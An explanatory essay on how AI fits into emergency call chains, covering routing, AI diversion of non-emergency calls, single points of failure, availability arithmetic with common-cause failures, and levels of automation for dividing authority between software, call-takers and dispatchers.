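# Dividing authority between AI, people and fixed bypasses in emergency systems

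## Emergency call chains and where AI sits in them

An emergency call chain is the sequence of people and machines that a request for help must pass through before someone acts on it. When a person dials 911 in the United States or 999 in Britain, a telephone network carries the call to a call centre, where a call-taker answers it and a dispatcher sends an ambulance, a fire engine or the police. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) puts the number of 911 calls at over 240 million a year.

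Many call centres now give part of this work to AI, which here means software that turns speech into text, holds a spoken conversation or classifies a request. An AI intermediary is an AI system that answers, sorts, translates, holds or forwards requests in the call chain. Once a centre installs one, somebody has to decide how far to trust it and how callers get help when it is wrong or out of order.

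### From the dialled number to the crew

The telephone network first determines where to send the call. Cal OES's *9-1-1 Operations Manual* (2022), the handbook of California's emergency services office, describes the steps for a landline in the state. The local exchange puts the call on a line that carries only 911 traffic. There are enough of these lines that about one attempt in a hundred gets a busy signal. The line leads to a selective router, a switch that looks up the caller's number, finds the zone for the caller's address and passes the call to the centre serving that zone. Each zone corresponds to one combination of police, fire and medical services, so the lookup also identifies which agencies cover the caller.

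Because a mobile phone has no fixed address, carriers for years routed its emergency calls by the cell tower that picked them up. Near a county border, that tower may be in a different county from the caller. *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* (2024), from the US telecommunications regulator, the FCC, cites an industry estimate that 12% of calls routed this way reached the wrong centre. At that rate, nearly 19 million of the 158 million mobile 911 calls made in 2022 would have been misrouted. The call-taker then has to transfer the caller, which takes about a minute according to anecdotal accounts the FCC collected. The FCC notes that these misroutes generally happen when tower routing is working as designed.

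The FCC's 2024 rule requires carriers to route emergency calls by the phone's own position whenever the network can place it within 165 metres at 90% confidence, and to use the best available information otherwise. Automated systems were therefore already making a consequential decision early in the call chain, with a written condition and fallback, before chatbots were introduced there.

When the call arrives, equipment at the centre sends the caller's number to a location database, which returns an address to the call-taker's screen. The call-taker works out what has happened, where, how urgent it is and whether it is an emergency. Britain splits this work into two stages. Operators at the telecoms company BT answer every 999 call, ask which service the caller needs and connect the caller to the right control room. They filter out roughly 30% of calls as repeats, misdials or nuisance calls.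 Screening callers before they reach a specialist is an old practice, but until recently only people did it.

The dispatcher decides which crew to send. According to RapidSOS, which sells software to call centres, some centres have one person answer calls and dispatch crews, while others separate the roles. Where the roles are separate, the dispatcher relies on what the call-taker typed and so passes a wrong house number on to the crew.

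The last links are the radio, the terminal in the vehicle and the crew, who judge for themselves what to do on arrival. Information also flows back to the dispatcher. Dispatch software tracks each police officer's status and alerts the dispatcher when an officer has not responded within a set time, according to *Public Safety Dispatch Centers 102* by the equipment maker Zetron. The dispatcher then tries to reach the officer.

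### Where AI works in the chain

The best documented use of AI is on non-emergency lines, because most of what reaches an emergency centre is not an emergency. Kane, who manages operations at the 911 centre in Arlington County, Virginia, reports in *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* that the county took 264,414 administrative calls in 2022 and 78,552 calls to 911. (A PSAP, or public safety answering point, is a 911 call centre.) That year staff entered 24,097 calls about fire alarms, which Virginia requires owners to report when they are out of service, and 320 structure fires. Alarm and towing calls took up three hours of every shift.

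Arlington responded by putting an Amazon speech system on its non-emergency line. Callers first hear an instruction to hang up and dial 911 if they have an emergency. They then state their reason for calling, and the software compares their words with lists of phrases for topics such as storm damage or a towed car. If it finds a match, it asks them to confirm the topic. Callers who answer "no" go to a call-taker, while those who answer "yes" can accept a text message with a link to the right web page, after which the system ends the call.

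Kane counts about 285 redirected calls a day between May 2024 and February 2025. Administrative calls fell by 22,167 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. The software cannot account for all of that drop, because the county also hired a contractor to handle notices of private tows. Staff had entered 19,318 of these notices in 2022.

Other centres report similar figures. In Monterey County, California, the automated system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 without a call-taker, the county's 911 director reported in NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*. The system sends callers reporting an injured seal straight to the Marine Mammal Center and passes requests it cannot interpret to a person, according to Monterey County Now. Jeffcom, in Jefferson County, Colorado, cut its non-emergency calls by up to 40%, according to NTIA's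 *AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025). These figures measure calls that staff did not have to take, so they may include callers who gave up on the system as well as those it helped.

The San Diego sheriff's office switched on a similar system on 6 March 2026. A captain there told Government Technology that it "doesn't touch 911 at all". Before that, non-emergency calls went through the 911 dispatch centre and waited while dispatchers handled more urgent ones.

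Screening repeat calls brings AI closer to the emergency line. One crash on a busy road can produce dozens of calls, and *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes how the city lets software question some 911 callers near a known crash. But a filter that treats similar calls as duplicates could be right about almost all of them and still miss an urgent one. Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance* describes a dispatch centre where about 600 people rang a non-emergency line within two hours to report a power outage, and one of them needed help with a lifesaving medical device.

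Transcription and translation tools support the call-taker during the conversation. Nashville has used live transcription since June 2024, according to a March 2025 list of AI uses from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). New Orleans uses machine translation until a human interpreter joins the line, its director told NTIA. CISA credits translation and transcription tools in New Orleans and elsewhere with 70% faster call processing but does not explain how the figure was calculated.

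Software can also analyse a medical call as it happens and suggest a diagnosis, for instance by alerting the call-taker to signs of cardiac arrest. Callers can't tell when this is happening. EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, reported in *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) that Seattle's fire department had used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public.

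Queue ranking changes the order in which callers get an answer. In a traditional centre, all calls wait in the same queue regardless of urgency. NTIA describes software that sorts calls as they arrive, and callback systems that rank dropped calls for staff to return.

Further from the caller, AI reviews the work of staff. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, it monitors calls for keywords and alerts a supervisor, who can listen in. In North Central Texas, supervisors were testing a program that flags a call-taker who has handled several tragic calls. CISA lists both examples, along with gunshot detectors and wildfire sensors. With these devices, the request for help starts with a machine, so there may be no caller to question.

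### How many centres use it, and why

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. A day later, the security trade site SecurityInfoWatch put the share "using or exploring" AI at two-thirds (*Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI*, 2026). Both figures appear to come from the same survey, with the second using a looser category. APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications staff, and RapidSOS, which sells AI, conducted the survey.

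I would not read either number as the share of centres where AI deals with callers.

The 42% includes centres that are only evaluating a product. The respondents are also individuals, so a large centre may be counted several times. Carey reported that they named transcription, non-emergency calls and translation as the places for AI to start, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human workers. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* also gives a figure of 42%, but for the share of centres that do not yet use AI and would like to.

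Interest in AI comes mainly from a shortage of staff. In the survey behind the Built In article, 74% of 1,379 call-centre workers reported open positions and 58% reported difficulty hiring. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) received 2,948,076 emergency calls in 2024 and answered 2,400,789. Some of the other 547,000 or so callers will have misdialled and hung up at once, and others presumably gave up waiting. New Orleans officials told Tyler that centres cannot reach full staffing even when they have the money.

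Burnout has overtaken staffing shortages as the top concern in an annual survey by the software company Carbyne and NENA, another professional association, according to NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025). Carbyne supplies the New Orleans screening tool, so this survey too has a sponsor with an interest in the results.

A centre that buys AI because it is short of staff also has too few people to monitor the AI and take over when it stops.

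### Terms for describing the arrangement

A link is in series if the request cannot get through without it, and alongside if it can fail without stopping the request. BT's operators are in series, so when a technical fault disrupted the transfer of 999 calls for over ten hours on 25 June 2023, 9,641 callers could not reach the emergency services (DSIT, *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023*).

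The voice system on Arlington's non-emergency line is in series for anyone who rings that number. Live transcription is alongside, as long as the call-taker can still hear the caller. Translation is in series when the caller and call-taker share no language and no interpreter is on the line, because the call then depends on it. Otherwise it is alongside. A satnav is likewise in series for a driver who has no map and does not know the road.

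Authority is the power to take or block an action without anyone else's consent. Responsibility means being answerable for the outcome. When software orders the queue, a call-taker can have responsibility without authority, because callers who waited too long complain to the person who picks up. The software can have authority over who waits or when a call ends, but it cannot be held responsible. It can be given more or less authority, and engineers describe the degrees using scales known as levels of automation.

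An override cancels or replaces someone else's decision. A bypass is a route to help that does not pass through the AI or depend on it. On Arlington's line, saying "no" to the proposed topic is an override, which works only if the software registers the word and transfers the call, while hanging up and dialling 911 is a bypass.

Emergency systems that don't use telephones have call chains too. A fire alarm passes a signal from a detector through a control panel to someone who can send a fire engine. A cockpit warning runs from a sensor through a computer to a pilot. The shutdown system of a chemical or nuclear plant runs from a sensor through control logic to a valve, a control rod or an operator. Designers of these systems have decades of experience, including bad accidents, with machines placed between a danger and the person able to deal with it, while call centres have had a few years.

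Anyone who adds AI to such a chain has to decide what it may do alone, who can overrule it in time, and what still works without it. These questions are easy to answer for Arlington's non-emergency line. The system may text a link and end the call, the caller can refuse, and 911 is still available. Mistakes on that line are usually minor, and most just mean that someone takes longer to find a towed car.

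## Mapping the chain and finding single points of failure

A single point of failure is a link whose failure alone stops a request from getting through. Some links are easy to miss because they never carry the caller's voice, so operators need to map the whole chain before deciding how much to trust any part of it.

### Drawing the chain

To draw the chain, someone first follows a single call from the caller's phone to the crew's radio and lists everything that has to work on the way. NENA's *Next Generation 9-1-1 Guide for 9-1-1 Authorities* (2020) contains such a list for next-generation 911, the internet-based network that is replacing selective routers. The phone company's server fetches the caller's position from a location server and looks up which emergency network to use. The call then passes through a firewall to a routing proxy, the program that determines where the call goes next.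 The proxy fetches the position again, sends it to a database that holds a map of each call centre's area, receives a destination and forwards the call.

The location server and the map database don't carry the conversation, but the proxy relies on both to choose a centre. An AI system has similar dependencies that also belong on the list, such as a speech recogniser, a login service and a connection to the data centre where the model runs.

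Network plans are a poor source for the list. Brian Rosen, the principal architect of next-generation 911, investigates outages for state governments. In *Telecom Reliability Issues, as Applied to 9-1-1* (2024), a set of slides he labels as personal opinion, he writes that phone companies can no longer track how their networks are actually laid out. In his worst example, a single fibre cut brought down a significant part of Nebraska's 911 system. Somebody had set up a temporary workaround after an earlier cut, and it had stayed in place for 11 years.

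The next step is to turn the list into a block diagram. Links in series go in a row, and alternative routes go one above the other:

```
                  ┌── AI front end ──┐
caller ── network ┤                  ├ call-taker ── dispatcher ── crew
                  └────── bypass ────┘
```

Anyone can then find the single points of failure by covering one box at a time. If no unbroken line still runs from the caller to the crew, the covered box is a single point of failure. In this diagram, the network and the call-taker are single points of failure, but the AI is not. These may differ between callers, so the chain is worth redrawing for a caller who texts, one who speaks no English and one whose phone cannot report its position.

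### Dead, slow, wrong or partly working

For each link in the chain, the people drawing the diagram should ask what happens if it is dead, slow, wrong or only partly working. A backup that takes over when a link goes dead may do nothing in the other three cases.

A dead link is the easiest failure to handle, because the equipment before it can detect the missing reply and send the call elsewhere.

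A link can fail by replying too late. If callers give up after 30 seconds, an AI that takes 40 seconds to respond has failed them. Somebody has to set a time limit after which the system treats a slow link as failed. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 severe incidents on a cloud service for running AI models. About 60% of them began in the engine that runs the model, and about 40% of those were timeouts, so engine timeouts made up roughly a quarter of all the incidents.

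A link in the chain can fail by replying on time with a bad answer. From 5 August to 4 September 2025, a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model. Anthropic thanked users in its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), for reports that had helped it isolate the bug.

The fault can also be in the software around the model. In a later case, described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users of the company's coding assistant complained for six weeks because of three changes to that software, which affected different users at different times. Engineers who tested only the model would have found nothing wrong. A diagram with one box marked "AI" hides this kind of fault, so it helps to draw separate boxes for the model and the software around it.

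A partly working link passes its health checks but no longer does its job. In September 2025 a failed upgrade at the Australian operator Optus blocked emergency calls while ordinary calls still went through. Ranganathan and colleagues found that users received a general server error in 74% of the incidents studied. They take this as a sign that gaps in monitoring let the service keep sending requests to engines that could not handle them.

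Monitoring seems to be weaker for AI than for older cloud software. Chen, Yan and colleagues examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. Part of the gap may have closed since, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview at the time. Invalid output accounted for 14.5% of the AI incidents whose symptoms they classified, not counting any wrong answers that nobody noticed.

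Even a working monitor may be set too loosely for emergency calls. Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert from a monitor that triggers when more than 4% of requests fail over 60 minutes. If a centre with Arlington's 78,552 emergency calls a year used that monitor on an AI link, a steady failure rate of 3% would lose about six calls a day without triggering an alert.

### Calculating the outage time

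Availability is the share of time that a link works, and engineers often count it in nines. Three nines, or 99.9%, allows 8.76 hours of outage a year, and five nines, or 99.999%, allows about five minutes. NENA gives five nines as the usual measure for 911 networks.

The availability of a chain in series is the product of the availabilities of its links. Take an invented chain with a network at 0.9999, an AI front end at 0.995 and a call-taker position at 0.9995:

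0.9999 × 0.995 × 0.9995 = 0.9944

Callers cannot get through for 0.56% of the year, or about 49 hours. The AI causes nearly 44 of those hours. Without it, the same network and call-taker position would be unavailable for about five hours a year.

The AI figure is realistic for a system that depends on a commercial model. Google's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* promises 99.5% availability for its Gemini models, but only 95% for some of them. Amazon promises 99.9% in its *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023). Actual availability can be lower than either company's main promise. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) uses Anthropic's own status data to put the availability of its Claude service for developers at about 99.05% over 90 days. At that level, the example chain would be out for about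 88 hours a year, compared with 14 at Amazon's promised level.

A stage with a backup fails only when both the main link and the backup fail. If the AI is down with probability q, the bypass is down with probability r, and the two fail independently, then both are down with probability q × r. If the AI is down 0.5% of the time and the bypass 1% of the time, this is 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005, or about 26 minutes a year. The whole chain is then down for about 6 hours a year.

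But one event can disable both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and often describe it with a single number, β (beta), the share of a link's failures that also disable its backup. The probability that the stage fails becomes:

βq + (1 − β)qr

If 10% of AI failures also disable the bypass, the probability that both are down is 0.1 × 0.005 + 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.000545, and the chain is out for about 10 hours a year.

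| Arrangement | Availability of the chain | Outage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Network and call-taker, no AI | 0.9994 | 5.3 hours |
| AI in series, no bypass | 0.9944 | 49 hours |
| AI with an independent bypass | 0.99935 | 5.7 hours |
| AI with a bypass that 10% of AI failures also disable | 0.99886 | 10 hours |

The formula also helps decide what to improve. In the last arrangement, raising the bypass from 99% to 99.9% would save about 20 minutes a year, while halving β to 5% would save more than two hours. Shared failures also limit the benefit of adding copies of the same equipment. Ten components that each fail 1% of the time would all be down together with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ if they were independent. If 1% of each component's failures are shared by all ten, the probability is about 10⁻⁴.

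Engineers have little data for estimating β for software, so a centre should try several values. In the example, a β of 2% gives about 7 hours of outage a year, and a β of 30% gives about 19. If the AI and the bypass run in the same building on the same network, it is safer to plan with the higher figure.

If a bypass needs a signal to start, an undetected AI failure leaves callers with neither the AI nor the bypass, just as a shared failure would. If the monitor misses one in ten AI failures, callers are stuck during those failures, however good the bypass is. This is a reason to prefer a bypass that callers can start themselves, as callers to Arlington's non-emergency line can by dialling 911.

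The calculation also assumes that what happens earlier in the chain doesn't affect the call-taker. Monterey County's system resolved about 30% of its calls by itself. If a similar system stopped working, the callers it would have handled would also need a person, and they could end up waiting in a queue even if the bypass worked.

### What the AI and its backup share

To look for common causes, write under each box in the diagram everything it needs in order to work. Then do the same for each of those things, and mark any name that appears under both the AI and the bypass. Much of this information is in the hands of vendors, and a vendor may not know where its own suppliers run their services, so the questions have to go at least one level further down. These are common places to look:

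| Shared item | How one event disables both | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud region | The AI and the phone system behind the bypass run in the same data centres | Where each one runs, including suppliers' services |
| Power | A power cut stops the AI's local equipment and the call-takers' consoles | Which supply and which generator feeds each one |
| Login service | Neither the software nor the staff can sign in | What still works when nobody can log in, and when keys expire |
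| Vendor update | One faulty release reaches the main system and the standby | Whether both run the same software and update on the same day |
| Location data | Both use the same wrong address or boundary | Where each one gets the caller's position |

A call centre's systems can all depend on the same outside supplier. According to Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026), a single bug at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, took down thousands of other services on 18 November 2025. Buying AI from two vendors does not remove this risk if both run on the same infrastructure, a point Notebookcheck (2026) makes about consumer subscriptions. Notebookcheck considers a smaller model on the user's own hardware more dependable, though less capable. A call centre could use one as a standby, but it would still depend on the same power supply as the rest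 of the centre.

Loss of power has long been a common cause of failure, disabling several parts of a system at once. A windstorm in June 2012 left millions of Americans without 911 service, some of them for several days. *Improving Next Generation 911 Reliability and Interoperability* (2026), an FCC draft order, says the inquiry that followed found that phone companies could largely have avoided or reduced the damage by following the industry's own best practices. In 2013 the FCC required the companies to work towards removing single points of failure from critical 911 circuits, label those circuits and check every year that circuits meant to be separate still were. It also set requirements for backup power.

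Login failures are easy to overlook. The alert that Chen and colleagues reproduce includes six failures caused by expired secret keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves to each other. If the AI and the call-takers' software use keys renewed on the same day, both may stop working on the same day.

A software update can make identical standbys fail together. Engineers add spare equipment so that one unit can take over from another, but Rosen points out that a software bug affects all the copies. He also describes backups that nobody had checked and were not ready when needed.

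A check or backup that uses the same location data as the main system can fail because of the same error. In next-generation 911, the service that tests whether an address is valid uses the same map data as the database used to choose the call centre. An address affected by a map error can therefore pass the test, and the call can go to the wrong place. Similarly, if an AI and a call-taker both read the caller's address from one database, their agreement shows only that they read the same record, and the caller may be the only independent source.

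### What availability figures leave out

The availability that vendors promise determines when a customer gets money back. Google Cloud counts downtime only when more than 5% of requests return a server error for at least five minutes in a row. A service could reject one request in 25 all year, or stop completely for four minutes every hour, and still have perfect uptime under this rule. Wrong answers also count as uptime because the server returns no error.

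AWS counts only requests that return error code 500 as errors, and treats any five-minute interval without requests as fully available. If a centre switches to its bypass and stops sending requests to a broken AI, the official availability figure goes up. The agreement also excludes outages caused by software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model. OpenAI warns on its status page, *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025), that its figures combine all models, customer tiers and error types, so a particular customer's availability may differ.

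A centre therefore needs its own figure, and should count calls as well as hours. Software that listened for cardiac arrest on emergency calls in Copenhagen processed only 74.7% of the calls because of downtime. The centre also has to count errors. If an AI is up 99.5% of the time and sends 1% of the calls it handles to the wrong place, then out of 1,000 callers, about five find the system down and about ten are sent to the wrong place. The bypass helps those ten only if they or a call-taker realise that something is wrong. Server logs won't show these errors, so people have to check a sample of calls against the recordings.

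A yearly average also doesn't show how long each outage lasts or when it happens. Nordic APIs puts the median incident at roughly 90 minutes, but lists an Amazon fault whose effects lasted 22 hours and a Microsoft network failure that lasted 50. The 49 hours in the example could be about 33 outages of 90 minutes, which a centre might cover with overtime, or a single two-day outage, which it probably could not. A storm can also cut the power when the most people are calling, and the average counts an hour lost then the same as a quiet one.

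### When a call centre does not answer

Emergency networks have their own fallback for centres that cannot take calls. By default, a next-generation network sends a call to the centre whose area contains the caller. Before the routing proxy connects the call, it checks policy rules that can change the destination. NENA lists the conditions these rules can use, including the number of calls waiting, planned maintenance, equipment failure and the skills of the staff on duty. The rules depend on agreements between 911 authorities, so staff at the second centre should know that they may receive the calls.

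California's emergency services office (Cal OES, 2020) describes a centre with four positions, the desks where call-takers answer. In the older network, the number of incoming lines, the selective router and the centre's own equipment determined what happened to a call. In the new one, the centre's equipment reports the status of each position to the network. When all four are busy, the network can return a busy signal, queue the call or send it to another centre. When a call rings unanswered, the network can stop the ringing after a set time or send the call on. The other centre can be anywhere in California, and the first centre can change its own rules for handling these calls.

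This arrangement protects callers well when one centre fails, but less well when the shared network fails, since that can cut off the centre and its alternates together. The FCC warns that next-generation networks gather traffic from wide regions and carry it over long distances, which raises the risk of widespread outages if the design is poor. It has seen an increase in major outages across several states over the last decade. Rosen describes a remedy in which one state's 911 system takes over from another's. He wants the two systems to run different software so that one bug cannot stop both. However, the technical standard makes the takeover mechanism optional.

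The FCC adopted new reliability rules on 25 June 2026 in its *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*. The draft, published three weeks earlier, extended the rules to companies that provide location services, long-distance transport and conversion between old and new networks. It listed no category for AI that answers or sorts calls inside an emergency call centre.

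An AI front end can also stop the overflow rules from working. A rule for unanswered calls applies when a line keeps ringing, but an AI that picks up at once ends the ringing, even if no call-taker is free. Callers talking to the AI may not appear in the queue count either. The network would then treat the centre as available and keep sending it calls. To prevent this, the centre's equipment has to report a call as answered only when a person has taken it, and count callers still talking to the AI as waiting.

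## Describing how much authority the AI has at each step

A block diagram shows where an AI is in the call chain but not what it is allowed to do there. The same box could stand for software that suggests sending an ambulance or software that sends one. Engineers describe how much authority the AI has using levels of automation, a scale from the human doing everything to the machine doing everything.

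### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank introduced the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on operating underwater vehicles by remote control. Their original table ran to three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version that Sheridan published in 1992. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reprints it. For software that helps a dispatcher choose an ambulance, the ten levels would look like this:

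1. The software gives no help, and the dispatcher finds and sends an ambulance.
2. It lists every ambulance the dispatcher could send.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It sends that ambulance if the dispatcher approves.
6. It sends the ambulance unless the dispatcher vetoes it within a set time.
7. It sends the ambulance and always tells the dispatcher afterwards.
8. It sends the ambulance and tells the dispatcher only if asked.
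9. It sends the ambulance and determines for itself whether to tell the dispatcher.
10. It handles everything and ignores the dispatcher.

Levels 5, 6 and 7 differ in what happens when the dispatcher does nothing. At level 5, no ambulance leaves. At level 6, one leaves when the veto period ends, and at level 7, one has already left.

Suppose the software makes 10,000 suggestions, of which 200 are wrong. The dispatcher catches 80% of the mistakes in the suggestions they examine, but is free to examine a suggestion within the veto period only half the time. At level 5, the dispatcher eventually examines every suggestion and stops 160 of the wrong ambulances, so 40 go out, but about 5,000 ambulances leave late. At level 6, no ambulance waits longer than the veto period, but the dispatcher examines only 100 of the wrong suggestions in time and stops 80 of them, so 120 wrong ambulances go out.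 At level 7, all 200 go out, and the dispatcher has to call them back.

The best level depends on whether a delay or a mistake would do more harm, and on whether anyone can undo the mistake. A dispatcher can turn an ambulance round, so level 6 or 7 may be reasonable when even a short delay could do harm. Ending a call is harder to undo because the caller may not pick up again, so a centre might insist on level 5 for that step.

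How much authority the AI has in practice at level 6 also depends on the dispatcher's workload. If the dispatcher has time to check only one suggestion in ten before the ambulance leaves, 184 of the 200 wrong ambulances go out. The system is then close to level 7, even though its settings are the same.

From level 8 upwards, the dispatcher may not find out what the software did. A dispatcher who doesn't know the software has acted has little reason to ask.

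The scale includes only one human, but a call chain has several. On Arlington's non-emergency line, the software texts a link only if the caller accepts, which is level 5 for the caller. The call-takers take no part in the exchange and presumably learn of it only by checking the records, so for them it is level 8. Anyone assigning a level should therefore state whose consent it refers to.

### A level for each stage

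A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

Automating the first stage can determine what people know. Inagaki describes an aircraft whose engine catches fire during take-off. The sensors detect the fire, but the system holds back the fire bell until the aircraft reaches, for example, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the pilots commit to taking off. There are good reasons not to startle pilots at that moment. Software that filters out duplicate emergency calls can also keep information from people, but with less certainty about what is being held back.

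At the second stage, software turns raw data into something easier to use, such as a map that colours nearby mountains red, amber or green by their height relative to the aircraft. At the third stage, it suggests an action, such as "climb". At the fourth, it moves the controls.

Inagaki suggests that aircraft designers may have been too reluctant to automate the fourth stage. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, reacted at once to a warning that they were about to hit the ground, but left the speed brake extended. According to Inagaki, a mechanism that retracted the brake when the pilots applied maximum thrust could have prevented the crash. Pilots would hardly ever want full thrust and the speed brake together, so such a mechanism would rarely retract the brake when they wanted it extended.

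The stages can be applied to an emergency call. A woman rings to say that her father has collapsed, and a centre with an invented but plausible set of tools handles the call:

| Stage | What the software does | Level | How a person can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Turns the caller's words into text and enters the address | 7 | Listen to the caller and repeat the address back |
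| Analysing it | Shows the call-taker "probable cardiac arrest" | 4 | Ask about breathing and reject the label |
| Choosing an action | Selects the nearest free ambulance and allows 10 seconds for a veto | 6 | Select another ambulance within 10 seconds |
| Carrying it out | Sends the address to the crew and shows the dispatcher that it has done so | 7 | Call the crew by radio |

The vendor could describe this system as one that suggests a diagnosis, which is true of the step in the second row, but the step in the third row has far more effect on who gets an ambulance.

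The table also shows where an override comes too late. If the software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", it selects the ambulance nearest to number 50. The dispatcher sees a sensible choice for the address on the screen and has no reason to veto it. The veto at the third stage protects against a bad choice of ambulance but not a wrong address, which the call-taker has to catch at the first stage.

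Parasuraman and colleagues propose setting the levels by looking first at how each one affects the people who work with the machine, and then at the machine's reliability and the possible consequences of its decisions and actions. A centre considering level 6 for choosing ambulances would first ask whether dispatchers would still know which crews were free and have enough attention left to use the veto. The automation chapter of the *Human Factors Design Standard* (2003), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists some common problems with automation, which can distract people from their main task, increase their workload, bore them or make them complacent.

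If the dispatchers could cope, the centre would then estimate how often the software would choose badly and what the consequences could be. A problem at either step is a reason to try another level and repeat the questions. The order matters because a supplier's accuracy figure covers only the software, and a centre that starts with it may choose a level before considering the dispatchers.

### When a suggestion becomes a decision

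A suggestion leaves the choice to a person only if that person has time to question it. The collision avoidance system in airliners tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Inagaki places it at level 4 because it cannot move the controls itself. But pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, and they may disregard the instruction only if they are definitely sure it is wrong. Few pilots could become sure that quickly, so in most cases the system has in effect made the decision and the pilots carry it out.

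That may be the right design for a collision. The mistake would be to count the pilots as an independent check on the instruction.

The same can happen at a call-taker's desk. Suppose a call-taker needs 3 seconds to read a suggestion, 15 to check it by asking the caller a question and 2 to reject it. If the next step has to begin within 10 seconds, the call-taker doesn't have time to check the suggestion and reject it. The contract may put the system at level 4, but in practice it works more like level 7.

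People also stop questioning suggestions for reasons other than lack of time. A call-taker who sees only the software's summary has nothing to compare it with. A busy person will accept more suggestions if accepting one takes a single click and rejecting it requires a written reason. A long queue also leads people to accept more, since every check keeps another caller waiting.

A centre can learn how its system works in practice by timing these steps on ordinary shifts. The share of suggestions that staff accept is less useful, because 99% acceptance could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody checks it. Staff decisions on suggestions that later proved wrong are more informative. If dispatchers accepted 58 of 60 such suggestions, their approval adds very little protection.

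### The European aviation scale

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has a scale written specifically for AI. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, it classifies systems by what they do and how much authority the user keeps. EASA takes its examples from aviation, and the last column here applies the levels to call centres:

| EASA level | What the AI does | User's authority | Possible call-centre equivalent |
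|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full | Live transcription |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Full | Suggesting an ambulance |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Sending the ambulance that the dispatcher selected |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, sharing tasks with the user | Partial | Taking some calls during a surge while a call-taker supervises |
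| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who steps in when alerted | Limited | Handling calls alone and alerting a supervisor to problems |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable | Closing duplicate calls with nobody watching |

EASA (2026) has since released a proposed Issue 03, which covers Level 3 in more detail, and took comments on it until 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation directors in September, EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal. The same paper lists a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision. According to the essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal for Level 3 includes "delegated oversight", in which a separate system does the monitoring a person would otherwise do.

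EASA distinguishes Level 2 from Level 3 by the user's ability to intervene. At Level 2, the user must be able to intervene in every decision or action. At Level 3A, the user can override the system only where safety requires it, for example when a drone fleet supervisor ends one drone's flight after an alert. Software that gives a busy dispatcher too little time to veto a decision therefore does not belong at Level 2, even if the screen has a veto button. This is stricter than the ten-level scale, where a veto period of any length qualifies as level 6.

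The lower end of the scale is less strict. EASA puts software that organises incoming information at Level 1A and says the user keeps full authority. A program that ranks waiting callers would qualify if call-takers picked from the list themselves. Yet on a busy night they may never reach the bottom of the list, so the ranking determines who waits. A similar problem arises at Level 1B, which includes software that shows the user only some of the possible options. A dispatcher with full authority over the ambulances on the screen can hardly choose one the software left out.

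EASA gives each system one fixed level, the highest it can reach, and tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. This makes sense for approval, because a system that can act alone should meet the requirements for acting alone. Someone designing daily operations needs more detail. Inagaki points out that pilots usually steer by hand during take-off, often leave both course and altitude to the automation while cruising, and may take one of them back for the descent. A fixed division of those two tasks would therefore be impractical. A call centre might likewise use level 5 on an ordinary afternoon and level 6 during a storm. It should then record both levels, the condition for switching and who makes the switch.

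### Objections to levels of automation

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to placing systems on a single line from human control to machine control, because this implies that more automation must mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. One of his examples is surgical robots, which let surgeons make more precise cuts in hard-to-reach places. He accepts that some devices, such as airbags and pacemakers, have to act before a person could intervene.

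His diagram also marks too much automation and too much human control. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of too much automation. Its automatic flight control system depended on a single sensor, and its designers were so sure the system could not fail that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual control. Designers can prevent too much human control with interlocks. Jet engines, for example, allow reverse thrust only once a gauge in the landing gear shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

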